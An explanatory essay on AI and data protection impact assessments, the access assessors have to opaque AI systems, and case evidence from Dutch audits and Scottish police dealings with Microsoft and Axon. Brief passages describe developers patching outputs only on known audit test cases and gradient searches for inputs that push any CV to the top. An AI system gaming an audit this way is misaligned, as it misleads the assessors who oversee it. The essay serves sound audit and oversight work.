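# What the track record of impact assessments shows about evaluating opaque AI systems

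## What an impact assessment does and what its assessor can see

An impact assessment is a structured study of the harm a system may do and the measures that would reduce it. An organisation carries one out before it starts using the system, and again during use if conditions change. Governments have long required such studies for dams and motorways. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) whenever a new use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Canada's federal government has since added its own requirements for automated decisions, New York City for hiring software, and the EU's AI Act for high-risk AI.

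Meeting these duties requires the assessor, meaning whoever makes the assessment, to find out what the system does and where its data goes. Often the assessor can't, because suppliers sell software as a finished service and the part that matters may run on the computers of a company with which the buyer has no contract.

In an invented example, a public hospital in an EU country buys a tool from a small software company to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The tool passes each CV to a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. A second, much larger company owns the model and runs it on rented servers. The hospital has to make the impact assessment.

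### From description to decision

The GDPR sets the minimum contents of a DPIA but does not prescribe a procedure. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a guide for organisations, puts the steps in the same order as most other methods.

The assessor starts by describing what information the system collects, who receives it and how long they keep it. For the hospital, this means finding out which parts of a CV reach the software company, which parts are passed on to the model's owner, and whether either of them keeps a copy. Everything later in the assessment depends on this description. The assessor then asks whether the tool is necessary, which means asking whether it would achieve its purpose and whether something less intrusive, such as a recruiter with a checklist, would do as well.

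Then the assessor lists the risks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft common form in March 2026. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has separate tables for harm from a system that works as designed and harm from accidents, malfunctions and attacks. The first table would cover a hiring tool that ranks every applicant with a career break lower, and the second would cover a leak of CVs.

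The assessor scores each risk for likelihood and severity. In the Irish regulator's sample form, likelihood is remote, possible or probable, severity is minimal, significant or severe, and the two together give an overall risk of low, medium or high. The EDPB lets the organisation choose the scale but adds that a very severe harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. Its risk table has no column for how sure the assessor is, so a reader can't tell whether a rating of "possible" rests on a month of testing or on a guess unless the assessor says which.

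After scoring, the assessor chooses measures to reduce the risks, such as deleting CVs after three months, removing names, and having a recruiter read every application, then scores the risks again to find the residual risk. The EDPB form allows four decisions at that point: abandon the project, approve it, approve it on conditions, or consult the regulator. The last step is review, which is repeated. The Irish guide cites a recommendation from EU regulators to reassess after three years, or sooner if circumstances change quickly. Circumstances change quickly with AI because the model's owner can replace the model overnight, making the hospital's description out of date even though the hospital has changed nothing.

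A DPIA involves some guesswork by design, even when no supplier has refused to answer questions. Kloza, Calvi and colleagues (2020), in *Data protection impact assessment in the European Union*, set out a more elaborate, eleven-step method and accept that assessors may have to rely on estimates and incomplete information, because the processing usually hasn't begun.

### The legal duties in outline

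Article 35 of the GDPR contains the duty to assess. It names three clear cases: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For the rest, the Data Protection Commission relays a rule of thumb. Regulators have a list of warning signs, among them scoring people, new technology and data about people in a weak position, such as employees, and a project that shows two of them will need a DPIA. The hospital's tool shows several. The duty falls on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. It may hire a consultant to do the work but stays accountable for it. It must take the advice of its data protection officer if it has one, and it must ask the people affected for their views "where appropriate". It need not publish the result.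 (Many organisations that owe a DPIA never make one.)

If the risk is still high after the measures are applied, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before going ahead. The regulator then has up to eight weeks, extendable by six, to reply with written advice. The weakness of this rule is that the controller scores the risk itself, so a hospital that rates an unexamined risk as medium doesn't have to consult the regulator.

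Both articles remain unchanged for now. The Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October the member states' position on a package that would amend the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the package now goes into negotiation with the other EU institutions. The common form is further along, with a public consultation that ran until 9 June 2026. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) commits all national regulators to adopting the form after that consultation, either as their only form or as a template for their own.

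Canada's algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a government questionnaire that federal departments fill in when they plan to automate all or part of a decision about people. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines the safeguards, including how much a human must take part in the decision. Departments publish their results. The AIA mostly scores fixed answers, while a DPIA is mostly written argument, so AIAs are easier to compare but also easier to fill in without much thought.

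New York City's bias audit, under Local Law 144, is narrower than either. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool shortlists 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark, and the audit leaves out necessity, data flows and every harm other than unequal selection. An auditor can complete it from a table of outcomes without examining the tool itself.

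The EU AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires this of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, what specific harms those people face, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if a harm occurs. They must then notify the supervising authority of the result. The article has no explicit necessity test and no counterpart to the GDPR's prior consultation.

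Nobody has to carry out this assessment yet. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the assessment covers. Systems meant for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the most consequential of the changes. The same regulation lets an organisation refer to its DPIA, or copy parts of it into the new assessment, wherever the two overlap. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the new assessment to data protection. The worry is reasonable, because a DPIA of the hospital's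 tool might cover CV storage thoroughly but include little about who gets the jobs.

### Who knows what along the chain

In the hospital's case, the software company is a processor, a firm that handles data for the controller, and the model's owner is a sub-processor, the processor's contractor. Under the AI Act, the software company is the tool's provider and the hospital is its deployer.

Each of them knows a different part. The hospital knows its applicants, its vacancies and what recruiters do with a ranking. The software company knows the instructions it gives the model and the filters it has added. The model's owner knows, at least in part, how it trained and tested the model, and it knows how long its servers keep the data they receive. The regulator knows the least until somebody files something with it or it opens an investigation.

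It still makes sense to have the hospital do the assessment, because harm depends on how the system is used. The same ranking does little damage if a recruiter reads every application and a great deal if nobody opens the bottom half, and only the hospital knows which will happen. But suppliers further up the chain have most of the remaining facts, and the hospital has to ask for them.

The law gives some organisations more help than others in getting information from their suppliers. As Kloza and colleagues note, the GDPR obliges a processor to assist the controller. The AI Act requires the deployer to assess risks taking into account the information that the provider must supply with the product. The 2026 amendments go further, but mostly between companies. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk product, the original firm must now provide adequate documentation, disclose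 known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Whoever supplies a model for a high-risk product must agree in writing with the product's maker what information and technical access it will give. Breaches can lead to fines. In the example, the software company can therefore expect some technical access to the model, but these provisions give no such right to the hospital, which has to sign the assessment.

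### Three causes of opacity

A system is opaque when the assessor cannot inspect its workings or data flows. The reasons may be technical, commercial or contractual, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the supplier knows the answer and won't give it. The hospital asks whether the model's owner keeps the CVs. Somebody there could look it up, but the hospital gets a link to a privacy policy. Such refusals are not always in bad faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that companies building the most capable AI systems have many details bearing on safety and security that are legitimately confidential. It adds that developers who let outsiders in usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and results. A contract clause or a legal power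 to require disclosure can overcome this kind of opacity.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know either. The software company may never have checked how its tool treats nurses over fifty-five, or the model's owner may have kept no usable record of which web pages went into the training data. A right to information doesn't help in these cases, because the information won't exist until somebody runs the test or starts keeping the record. The AI Act's new duty to disclose *known* limitations has the same gap, because a supplier that does little testing knows of few limitations to disclose.

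Sometimes nobody can explain a model's output, at least for now. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted gradually during training. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but no one can reliably tell from them why the model ranked one applicant seventh and another eighth. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, gives partial accounts that a better contract or a more diligent supplier would not complete. The hospital can test what the tool does, add safeguards for what it cannot explain, or decide against the purchase.

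The hospital can't easily tell these three situations apart, because the supplier can truthfully say "We are unable to provide that information" in all of them. A useful follow-up question is whether anyone at the supplier has the answer.

### Four kinds of access

How much an assessor can learn also depends on how much access the supplier allows. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts and extends them for AI.

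With **black-box access**, an assessor can only send inputs and see outputs. The hospital could write a hundred pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one of each pair has a two-year career break, and compare the rankings. It would learn whether the break lowers an applicant's ranking, but not whether the cause is the model or a filter the software company has put in front of it, since the hospital sees only their combined result. It would also learn nothing about the CVs it didn't think to write, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

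**Grey-box access** adds some internal information. For example, if the tool gives each applicant a mark out of ten, the hospital might also see the probability the model attached to each possible mark. An applicant's 7 may look like a firm judgement to the recruiter, even if the model gave the 7 a probability of 48 per cent and a 4 a probability of 45 per cent. Other suppliers might show the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, although that text may not match the process that produced the mark. Some forms of grey-box access allow much more analysis. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an examiner run any white-box analysis through an interface but makes it impossible to copy the model's weights.

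An examiner with **white-box access** has the whole model, including its weights, its architecture and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a CV). A specialist could check whether those values still encode an applicant's sex after the software has removed the name. The specialist could also use gradients, which measure how the output shifts with each small change to the input, to search systematically for a phrase that lifts any CV to the top. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Few hospitals employ anyone who can do this. Even a hospital that did could not learn from the weights who stores the CVs or for how long, which are the first things a DPIA covers.

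That information requires **outside-the-box access**, meaning access to the material around the model, such as training data, source code, internal test results and the staff who did the work. The hospital might find the storage period in the software company's contract with the model's owner. It might also discover that the company had tuned the ranking on ten years of one clinic's past hires, and trace the penalty for career breaks to that data. An examiner can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, and vice versa. Someone with only the documents cannot test the model, while the weights alone are not enough to check what the training data contained. Casper and colleagues conclude that both kinds of access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone. They also warn that outside-the-box access can mean anything from a short summary sheet about the model to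 the complete records of its training and testing.

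## How often assessments are made and how good they are

Researchers have yet to show that impact assessments reduce harm, and few have tried to measure whether they do. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how organisations use privacy impact assessments, including the DPIA, which grew out of this older and broader practice. A search in November 2023 found 746 records, of which 45 studies were included in the review. Thirty of these contained original research. Of those, 28 used qualitative methods such as case studies and interviews, and four used surveys, including two that used both. The qualitative studies often omit the number of participants, and most do not explain how the researchers analysed what they heard.

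An assessment can be said to work if it alerts staff to risks they would otherwise have missed, changes the system's design, or reduces harm to people. Practitioners in these studies often report the first effect, but their accounts of the second are mixed. Some describe catching problems while they were still easy to fix, while others describe assessments that were written after the design was settled and then ignored. Showing that assessments reduce harm would require comparing similar projects with and without one, which case studies and a handful of surveys can't do. Neither that claim nor the claim that assessments are a waste of time has been proven.

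Researchers can use surveys and audits to answer easier questions, such as how many systems nobody assessed, how many assessments nobody published, and how many assessments are incomplete.

### Systems that nobody assessed

The most useful count comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit. For its report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), it asked 70 government organisations to list every AI system they were using, were trying out or had dropped in the past five years. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems in total. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, the organisations said they had made a risk assessment for 132 (46 per cent) and had made none for 81. They did not know whether they had made one for the other 74.

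The Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), puts the share of unassessed systems at more than half, counting both "none" and "don't know" answers. Combining them is defensible, because an organisation that doesn't know whether it has assessed a system is unlikely to be acting on the result. But organisations confirmed that they had no assessment for only 28 per cent of systems. They rated 30 systems as high-risk under the AI Act, and about a third of those had no assessment.

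The organisations reported these figures themselves, and the auditors did not check them or read the assessments. The auditors also accepted almost anything as a risk assessment. Most were DPIAs, but the list includes quick scans and a business case, so 46 per cent is probably too high as a measure of full assessments.

Many of the unassessed systems, however, were experiments, and several organisations said they would do the assessment when they put the system into use, which is too late for a trial that uses real people's data in a high-risk way. Others said their system handled only public information or no personal data. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government agreed that a sound risk analysis matters and pointed out that the AI Act would make one compulsory for high-risk systems. So failing to assess some of these systems was bad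 practice but broke no rule.

The organisations also rated the risk of their own systems, and a low rating exempts them from most of the AI Act's requirements. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, called this an incentive to classify a system as minimal risk. Of three organisations that used AI to compare fingerprints, one classified it as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The auditors acknowledge that the three may have used it for different purposes, and the class depends on the purpose.

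The EU's institutions have their own regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), and a data protection law that closely follows the GDPR. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents preliminary results from 72 institutions. They had carried out 242 DPIAs since 2018, whereas the previous survey, in 2020, had found only 17 finished ones. Three institutions had each done more than 20, while 41 had done one or none. García Sánchez reports that 31 had never done a DPIA, but the conclusions describe the same 31 as including institutions that had done some, though none of the kind the EDPS asked to see.

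Nobody knows how many DPIAs the 72 institutions should have carried out. A small agency may do nothing that requires one, and García Sánchez saw no structural problem in how institutions recognised risks when screening new projects. The survey therefore provides good evidence that DPIAs have become more common, but almost no evidence of how many are missing.

Some public bodies do keep their DPIAs current. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, reported to parliament that government auditors had sampled six DPIAs at his own ministry and found all six formally adopted and up to date. The ministry tracks its DPIAs on a dashboard. The sample was small, though, and an up-to-date DPIA can still be of poor quality.

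### Assessments that nobody outside can read

Few controllers publish their DPIAs. Only eight of the 72 EU institutions had a policy of doing so.

Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, found much the same in a wider mix of organisations. They ran an anonymous online questionnaire in March 2025 for people who had taken part in a DPIA, and got 29 usable responses. Two respondents said their organisation publishes its DPIAs, and 12 said theirs shares them with outsiders on request. The researchers recruited through professional networks and LinkedIn, which probably attracted people who care about data protection more than most. If so, the true publication rate is lower still. The survey provides no evidence about organisations that never make a DPIA, because it excluded them.

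Secrecy makes later assessments worse because organisations can't easily learn from each other's DPIAs. Nine of the 29 respondents use other DPIAs to identify risks and 12 use them to find measures, but Hansen and colleagues infer that most of these DPIAs come from the respondent's own organisation. A hospital buying its first AI hiring tool would learn a lot from the DPIA of a hospital that bought the same tool last year, but it may not be able to find it.

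Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell an unpublished assessment from one that was never done. Canada should be an exception, since federal departments have to publish their AIAs. The Open Government Portal has at least nine, including those for a veterans' mental health benefit, facial recognition in the passport programme, and the reading of vaccination proofs in ArriveCAN, an app for travellers. Another, closer to the hospital's case, covers a trial of Knockri, a staffing tool.

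The federal AI register lists 409 systems. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presented it as a step towards public trust and responsible use. Dividing the number of AIAs by 409 would not give a compliance rate, even with a complete count of AIAs, because AIAs are required only for automated decisions about people, while the register covers AI uses in general. A tool that transcribes meetings can be on the register without needing an AIA. A decision system built entirely from fixed rules can need one even though it contains no AI.

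The denominator for a real compliance rate would be the number of systems that make or help to make decisions about people, and the register is a poor guide to that number. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bureaucratic Silences* that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making". If a system in the register has no AIA on the portal, it may never have needed one, or the department may have skipped it or not yet posted it.

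### Assessments that leave out the people affected

The best evidence on quality comes from 79 DPIAs that the EDPS collected and read. It asked each institution for its last two (ten each from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat), counting only those where the institution had decided not to consult the EDPS. The sample isn't random, because it excludes any project an institution thought risky enough to refer. But regulators reviewed the actual documents, so this is much stronger evidence than people's ratings of their own work.

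The main purpose of a DPIA is to assess risks to people's rights and freedoms, and 37 of the 79 did this inadequately. García Sánchez attributes much of this to institutions relying on information security methods. In the hospital's case, such a DPIA might cover encryption and stolen passwords at length but leave out the nurse whom the tool ranks last because she took two years off. Fifteen DPIAs lacked the legal minimum on necessity and proportionality. Most often, they covered whether the processing was necessary but not whether its benefits justified its effects on people. Only three of the 79 recorded consultation with representatives of the people affected, and 45 recorded some input from the data protection officer. One DPIA referred to "possible measures" without naming any.

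Many DPIAs also gave numerical risk scores without explaining how they were reached. These scores determine whether an institution has to consult the EDPS, and several institutions told the EDPS that they had never done so because their measures always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The EDPS had expected few consultations, but "definitely more than the ones received".

People who make DPIAs rate them more highly than the EDPS did. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 17 of the 29 respondents rated their organisation's results as good or very good, 11 as acceptable and one as poor. They were rating different documents from those the EDPS read, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. Still, the EDPS found a central failing in nearly half of its sample, which is a reason to discount the self-ratings.

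*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) examined the systems themselves rather than just their paperwork. It tested nine algorithms, each from a different public body, against a framework of basic requirements that the Court had developed the year before. Three met all the requirements. The other six had faults ranging from weak control over performance to possible bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecast where and when incidents were likely. Six of the nine bodies did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

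The Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of nine government algorithms met basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Those three matched traffic fines to number plates, checked the regularity of benefit payments, and decided whether people were medically fit to drive. The medical fitness system makes sensitive decisions automatically, so a system can do consequential work and still meet the standard. The auditors picked the nine partly for their risk and their effect on the public, so we can infer little from the pass rate about government algorithms as a whole. The result is still worrying because these systems deserved particular care.

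Poor templates are partly to blame for poor assessments. García Sánchez found that templates often had no suitable place to record risks unrelated to information security, and concluded that "bad templates invariably make for bad DPIAs". The best DPIAs came from checklists with written instructions and examples, especially when assessors had to give reasons for each ticked box.

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested how filling in an assessment form affects the person doing it. The subjects were 38 university students in a single 80-minute online class. They worked in small teams, with roles such as product manager and user representative, to assess an imagined video-chat agent. Half of the teams assessed a version for general use, and half assessed one that conducted first-round job interviews. Each team filled in Canada's AIA, a Microsoft template or a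 template from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council.

Before and after the exercise, each student chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety, and half chose a different one the second time. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and had no comparison group, so some students may have changed their minds just because they had spent an hour talking about AI. The differences between templates are more persuasive. Five students named stereotyping as a top concern only after the exercise, and all five had used the Microsoft template, which includes a question about it. Several who had used the US template began to worry about children, and only that template has a question about under-18s.

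So a form can prompt assessors to consider a risk, and they may never consider one that it leaves out. One student pointed out that the questions on Canada's form were often about whether a procedure existed, without specifying what the procedure should contain. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes later changes to the form, made in June 2025, that added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. A larger version of the classroom study could test whether assessors now find more risks.

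### How much of this comes from lack of access

Lack of access explains almost none of the secrecy, because an organisation that doesn't publish its assessment has the document and has decided not to release it. One reason may be concern about a supplier's confidential details, but the organisation could remove those and publish the rest.

It also explains only some of the missing assessments. The Dutch organisations had built 115 of their 287 current systems entirely themselves and bought 83. Even if none of the 83 had a risk assessment, 72 of the 155 systems with no known assessment would not be among the purchases. The organisations' reasons for not assessing mostly concerned timing and the type of data, not suppliers who refused to answer. One organisation did describe how buying from outside can lead to a missing assessment. It told the auditors that IT products increasingly contain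 AI, so a buyer can acquire an AI system without noticing.

Access matters most for the quality of assessments, but many faults in poor ones have nothing to do with it. An assessor can ask staff or applicants for their views, record the data protection officer's advice or explain a score without a supplier's help. Dutch public bodies have also neglected systems they could have examined. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported that the algorithms in an earlier audit "were not black boxes" and that auditors could analyse them.

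More recent evidence supports this. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, studied the software that Dutch public bodies use to pick out cases for checking. They sent a questionnaire to 86 bodies, 42 per cent of which answered most of it, and held group interviews with 11. Most of the tools were simple decision trees, which a person can read in full. Most bodies said they made DPIAs, but they were unsure how these related to the separate human rights assessments they were starting to make. Most of those interviewed had not made testing for discrimination an explicit part of their regular reviews, and some were still listing the tools they used. The low response makes the findings indicative at best, and the bodies that didn't answer may well be further behind.

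A body that doesn't test a decision tree for discrimination probably won't test a language model either, however much access it gets. But language models are much harder to test for those who want to, especially when another company owns the model. The 2022 audit found a similar ownership problem at the Dutch National Office for Identity Data, which had outsourced an algorithm that judges whether passport photographs are good enough, without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what. The office could not independently verify that the algorithm judged the photographs correctly, and the auditors warned that this could lead to discrimination. A better contract might have given the office the access it needed. The office had also never assessed the consequences for data protection, though it could have started that work without the supplier.

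In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 25 of the 29 respondents said they ask outside processors for information, and 20 also ask for a list of risks and measures. Only four have a processor on the assessment team, and only 11 involve third parties in describing the processing. Twenty-three named the complexity of the processing as one of their biggest difficulties. Only one named third parties' lack of knowledge, but respondents could choose at most three difficulties, from a list that did not include unhelpful suppliers. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this much contact is enough, and they did not find out what the processors sent back. García Sánchez, who had seen how some institutions used such material, advised them not to simply copy the supplier's documentation into their list of measures.

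## What happens when a supplier withholds information

Suppliers' answers to assessors seldom become public. In July 2025, however, the Scottish Police Authority (2025) responded to a freedom of information request by releasing two versions of a DPIA, the regulator's comments on the shorter one, and almost eight months of emails between Police Scotland and Microsoft.

The authority oversees Scottish policing and provides forensic services such as fingerprint and DNA analysis. It has no IT staff and relies on the systems of Police Scotland, the national force. Police Scotland planned to move both organisations to the cloud version of Microsoft 365, which includes email, file storage and the video-call program Teams. Their messages and files contain details of victims, witnesses, suspects and children. The two organisations are joint controllers, and Microsoft is their processor.

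UK law sets stricter rules for police data than for the CVs of the hospital's applicants. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 limits when a police body may send such data abroad and, in section 59, allows it to use only processors that guarantee sufficient safeguards. The two organisations therefore had to find out who would handle their data and in which countries.

### What the police asked and what Microsoft answered

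On 7 October 2024, Police Scotland asked for a map showing where data travels in each application and a list of sub-processors, with each one's location and role. Some sub-processors work in countries without an adequacy decision, the UK government's finding that a country protects personal data well enough. For those, Police Scotland asked for copies of the transfer risk assessments, in which a company studies whether data will stay protected in the destination country.

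Microsoft replied on 13 November, mostly with extracts from its standard terms and links to its website. It added that Scottish policing would have to judge for itself whether the legal requirements were met. Police Scotland wrote back the next day that the answers were not detailed enough. A week later it narrowed the question, asking which of the listed sub-processors would handle its data and whether it could use Microsoft 365 without them.

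Microsoft turned down several of the requests that followed. Police Scotland asked how its data would pass through the content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that speeds up online services, and Microsoft called the information commercially sensitive. It also declined to say what data, with names removed or disguised, two other contractors would receive. On 3 March 2025, it wrote that its contracts with sub-processors and any transfer risk assessments "are confidential and cannot be disclosed", and that section 59 did not require it to disclose them.

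Police Scotland first recorded that Microsoft had declined to say which of its worldwide locations would process the force's data. After a call in February, the force understood that Microsoft could not narrow them down. Microsoft stores the main content in the UK but runs technical support on a "follow the sun" model, passing work to engineers in whichever country is in office hours, so nobody can know in advance which engineer will deal with a future fault. With a better contract, Police Scotland might have obtained the transfer risk assessments, but a list of the countries that would handle its data may not have existed.

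Microsoft made some concessions on 27 May 2025. It offered a contract clause confirming that it had completed a transfer risk assessment for transfers out of the UK under the standard British agreement. It also offered wording that would let the chief constable enforce the data protection terms directly. The police would be able to take action if the confirmation proved false, but they still couldn't read the assessments.

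### How the authority recorded the refusal

The authority sent the regulator what it called a "light touch" version of the DPIA in April 2025 and completed a 72-page version in June. Risk 3(a) in the short version is that Microsoft will not provide the information the authority needs to determine whether it is complying with the law, particularly on sub-processors. The authority gave this a probability of 5 out of 5 (certain) and an impact of 3 (moderate), which multiply to 15, in the "high" band. It wrote "No mitigation" under measures to reduce the risk, so the residual risk stayed high, and added that Microsoft might later sign a code of conduct expected under new legislation.

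The probability is easy to justify because Microsoft had already refused. The impact is much harder to justify, because it should reflect what could happen to a witness or suspect if the data reached the wrong people, and the authority could hardly estimate that without knowing where the data would go.

The longer version gives the refusal the same score but describes it differently. The authority first wrote that Microsoft "will not" provide the information, then that the authority was "unable to determine" compliance. Other scores changed within those ten weeks. For example, the risk from a US law that allows secret surveillance of foreigners rose from 9 to 15 because the authority raised its impact rating from moderate to severe.

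### The regulator's reply

UK law has a version of the GDPR's prior consultation that covers police data. The authority submitted its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, on 3 April 2025 and got a reply on 15 May. The ICO accepted the case but gave no opinion on whether the project would break the law, because the DPIA did not contain enough detail for it to form one.

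Its main criticism was that the authority had described the risks as breaches of legislation rather than as harm to people. The EDPS found a similar failing in nearly half of the DPIAs it read. The authority had not analysed the different groups whose data it held, considered how people would exercise their rights, or explained how it had set the severity scores. The ICO also couldn't tell from the DPIA how the authority and Police Scotland divided their responsibilities. Even the central complaint, that Microsoft had withheld information, was vague because the risk assessment did not specify which information.

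The ICO also thought the authority had given too little attention to protections it could put in place without Microsoft's answers. One was to encrypt the data and keep the key, so that Microsoft's engineers could not read it. The short DPIA mentions this option and rejects it because it "comes with its own risks", without naming any.

Some of these faults came from sending the short version, and the ICO acknowledged that it had probably not seen the complete assessment. The June version examines ten countries and territories in turn, including China, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. It also explains the risks of keeping the key, such as losing the data for good if the key is lost. The authority should still have sent the full analysis, because it was asking a regulator to judge a high-risk project.

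The ICO did not treat Microsoft's refusal as a reason to stop. It advised the authority to assume that Microsoft would use every sub-processor on its list, and referred it back to guidance from the year before. In that guidance, which appears in the Scottish Police Authority's *FOI 2024/25-006* (2024), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney wrote that police bodies may use cloud services that process data abroad if appropriate protections are in place, and that the police body is responsible for checking those protections. She suggested asking whether the provider commits by contract to carry out transfer risk assessments, but did not suggest that the customer must read them.

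Microsoft relied on this letter when it refused, and the text supports Microsoft on this point. But Keaney also wrote that a customer with very sensitive data might want to make its own assessment of the provider's transfers. To do that well, the customer would need to know which countries the data was going to.

The ICO's reply neither approved nor blocked the project. The authority had to satisfy itself that the risks were acceptable before the project started, and it would not need to send a revised DPIA back to the regulator if no high residual risks remained. UK law allows the ICO to demand information directly from a processor, but its letter includes no plan to request any from Microsoft.

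### How much was already public

Microsoft defended itself by saying it had already published a great deal. Its March email listed web pages on data storage, sub-processors and security, and suggested that Police Scotland use them if it wanted to make its own transfer risk assessment. Microsoft also pointed out that the ICO itself used Microsoft 365 and had published its own DPIA.

Microsoft's website contained more information than the police seem to have known about. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hides key data flow information in plain sight* reports that the pages Microsoft had sent to Police Scotland suggested transfers to up to 34 countries. Other pages listed more than 100 countries from which Microsoft's staff or contractors might access customer data remotely. Owen Sayers, a security consultant and a critic of police use of these services, counted 105 countries and 148 sub-processors.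 One of the lists was dated 11 November 2024, two days before Microsoft first answered the police.

Sayers found the main page by filtering the site's search results for the word "personnel" and found no link to it from the index. He said it was impossible to tell whether this was bad presentation or deliberate. Microsoft did not dispute the figures and told Computer Weekly that it complies with all applicable laws.

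The defence is partly right, because the full list of countries with remote access was public and a longer search by the police would have found it. But Police Scotland had asked a direct question, and Microsoft replied with links to less complete pages. The full list also leaves out which countries will handle a particular customer's data and what Microsoft concluded about the risks in each.

Both organisations continued with the project. According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft refuses to divulge data flows to Police Scotland*, Police Scotland was still planning to introduce Microsoft 365. The authority said it was not using the system in the cloud and was working with Police Scotland and the ICO to understand and reduce the risks. It later said it knew about all the locations listed on Microsoft's website, but did not answer when asked how long it had known.

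The authority then revised the DPIA. The Scottish Police Authority's *FOI 2025/26-081* (2025) reproduces a request from someone who understood that the news about remote access had prompted the revision. The authority had told the requester that the new version went to the ICO on 1 September 2025. On 31 October, the authority released some of the requested records and refused or did not hold the others. Its published summary mentions no decision to adopt or reject the system. Eleven months after Police Scotland's first questions, the project had gone back to the regulator for a second opinion.

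### What Axon's documents revealed

The same authority was more successful with Axon, an American company that makes body-worn cameras for police. Axon had a contract to provide Scotland's Digital Evidence Sharing Capability, a system that police, prosecutors and courts use to share recordings, photographs and documents. The system runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

The authority required Axon to identify all its sub-processors and to show its transfer assessments and standard contract clauses. It learned that Axon had not done a transfer assessment, that some of the clauses were unsigned, and that others were older than the 2018 legislation they were supposed to satisfy. Computer Weekly's *Scottish police tech piloted despite major data protection issues* reports that the same checks also found some of Axon's services processing data in the United States, although the contract clearly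 required it to stay in the UK. Axon told the magazine that it works closely with customers to ensure effective safeguards are in place.

This is the best evidence in the Scottish records for insisting on seeing documents. If Axon had offered only a clause like Microsoft's, promising that the paperwork was in order, the authority might have accepted it. Microsoft is a far larger company with many more lawyers, and its assessments may be excellent, but the authority has no way to check.

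The questions about Axon's system also led to some changes. Microsoft added terms to its contract with Axon, and the partners switched off any service if nobody could guarantee that its data would stay in the UK. Microsoft later offered the Scottish police the same amendment for Microsoft 365, but told them that this product works differently and that it could not guarantee where the data would be processed.

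The authority knew it was treating the two companies differently. It wrote in the DPIA that if any company other than Microsoft had refused such information, "we would, in all likelihood, not progress with a tender bid". It also listed as a risk that people would think it was giving Microsoft special treatment.

Other organisations looked at Axon's system and reached different conclusions. The Crown Office, Scotland's prosecution service, stated in its own DPIA that all data stayed in Microsoft's UK data centres, but it also released a list of sub-processors showing that American companies would provide parts of the service. A supplier's documents are useful only if the assessor compares them with what the supplier has promised.

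### The Bridges judgment

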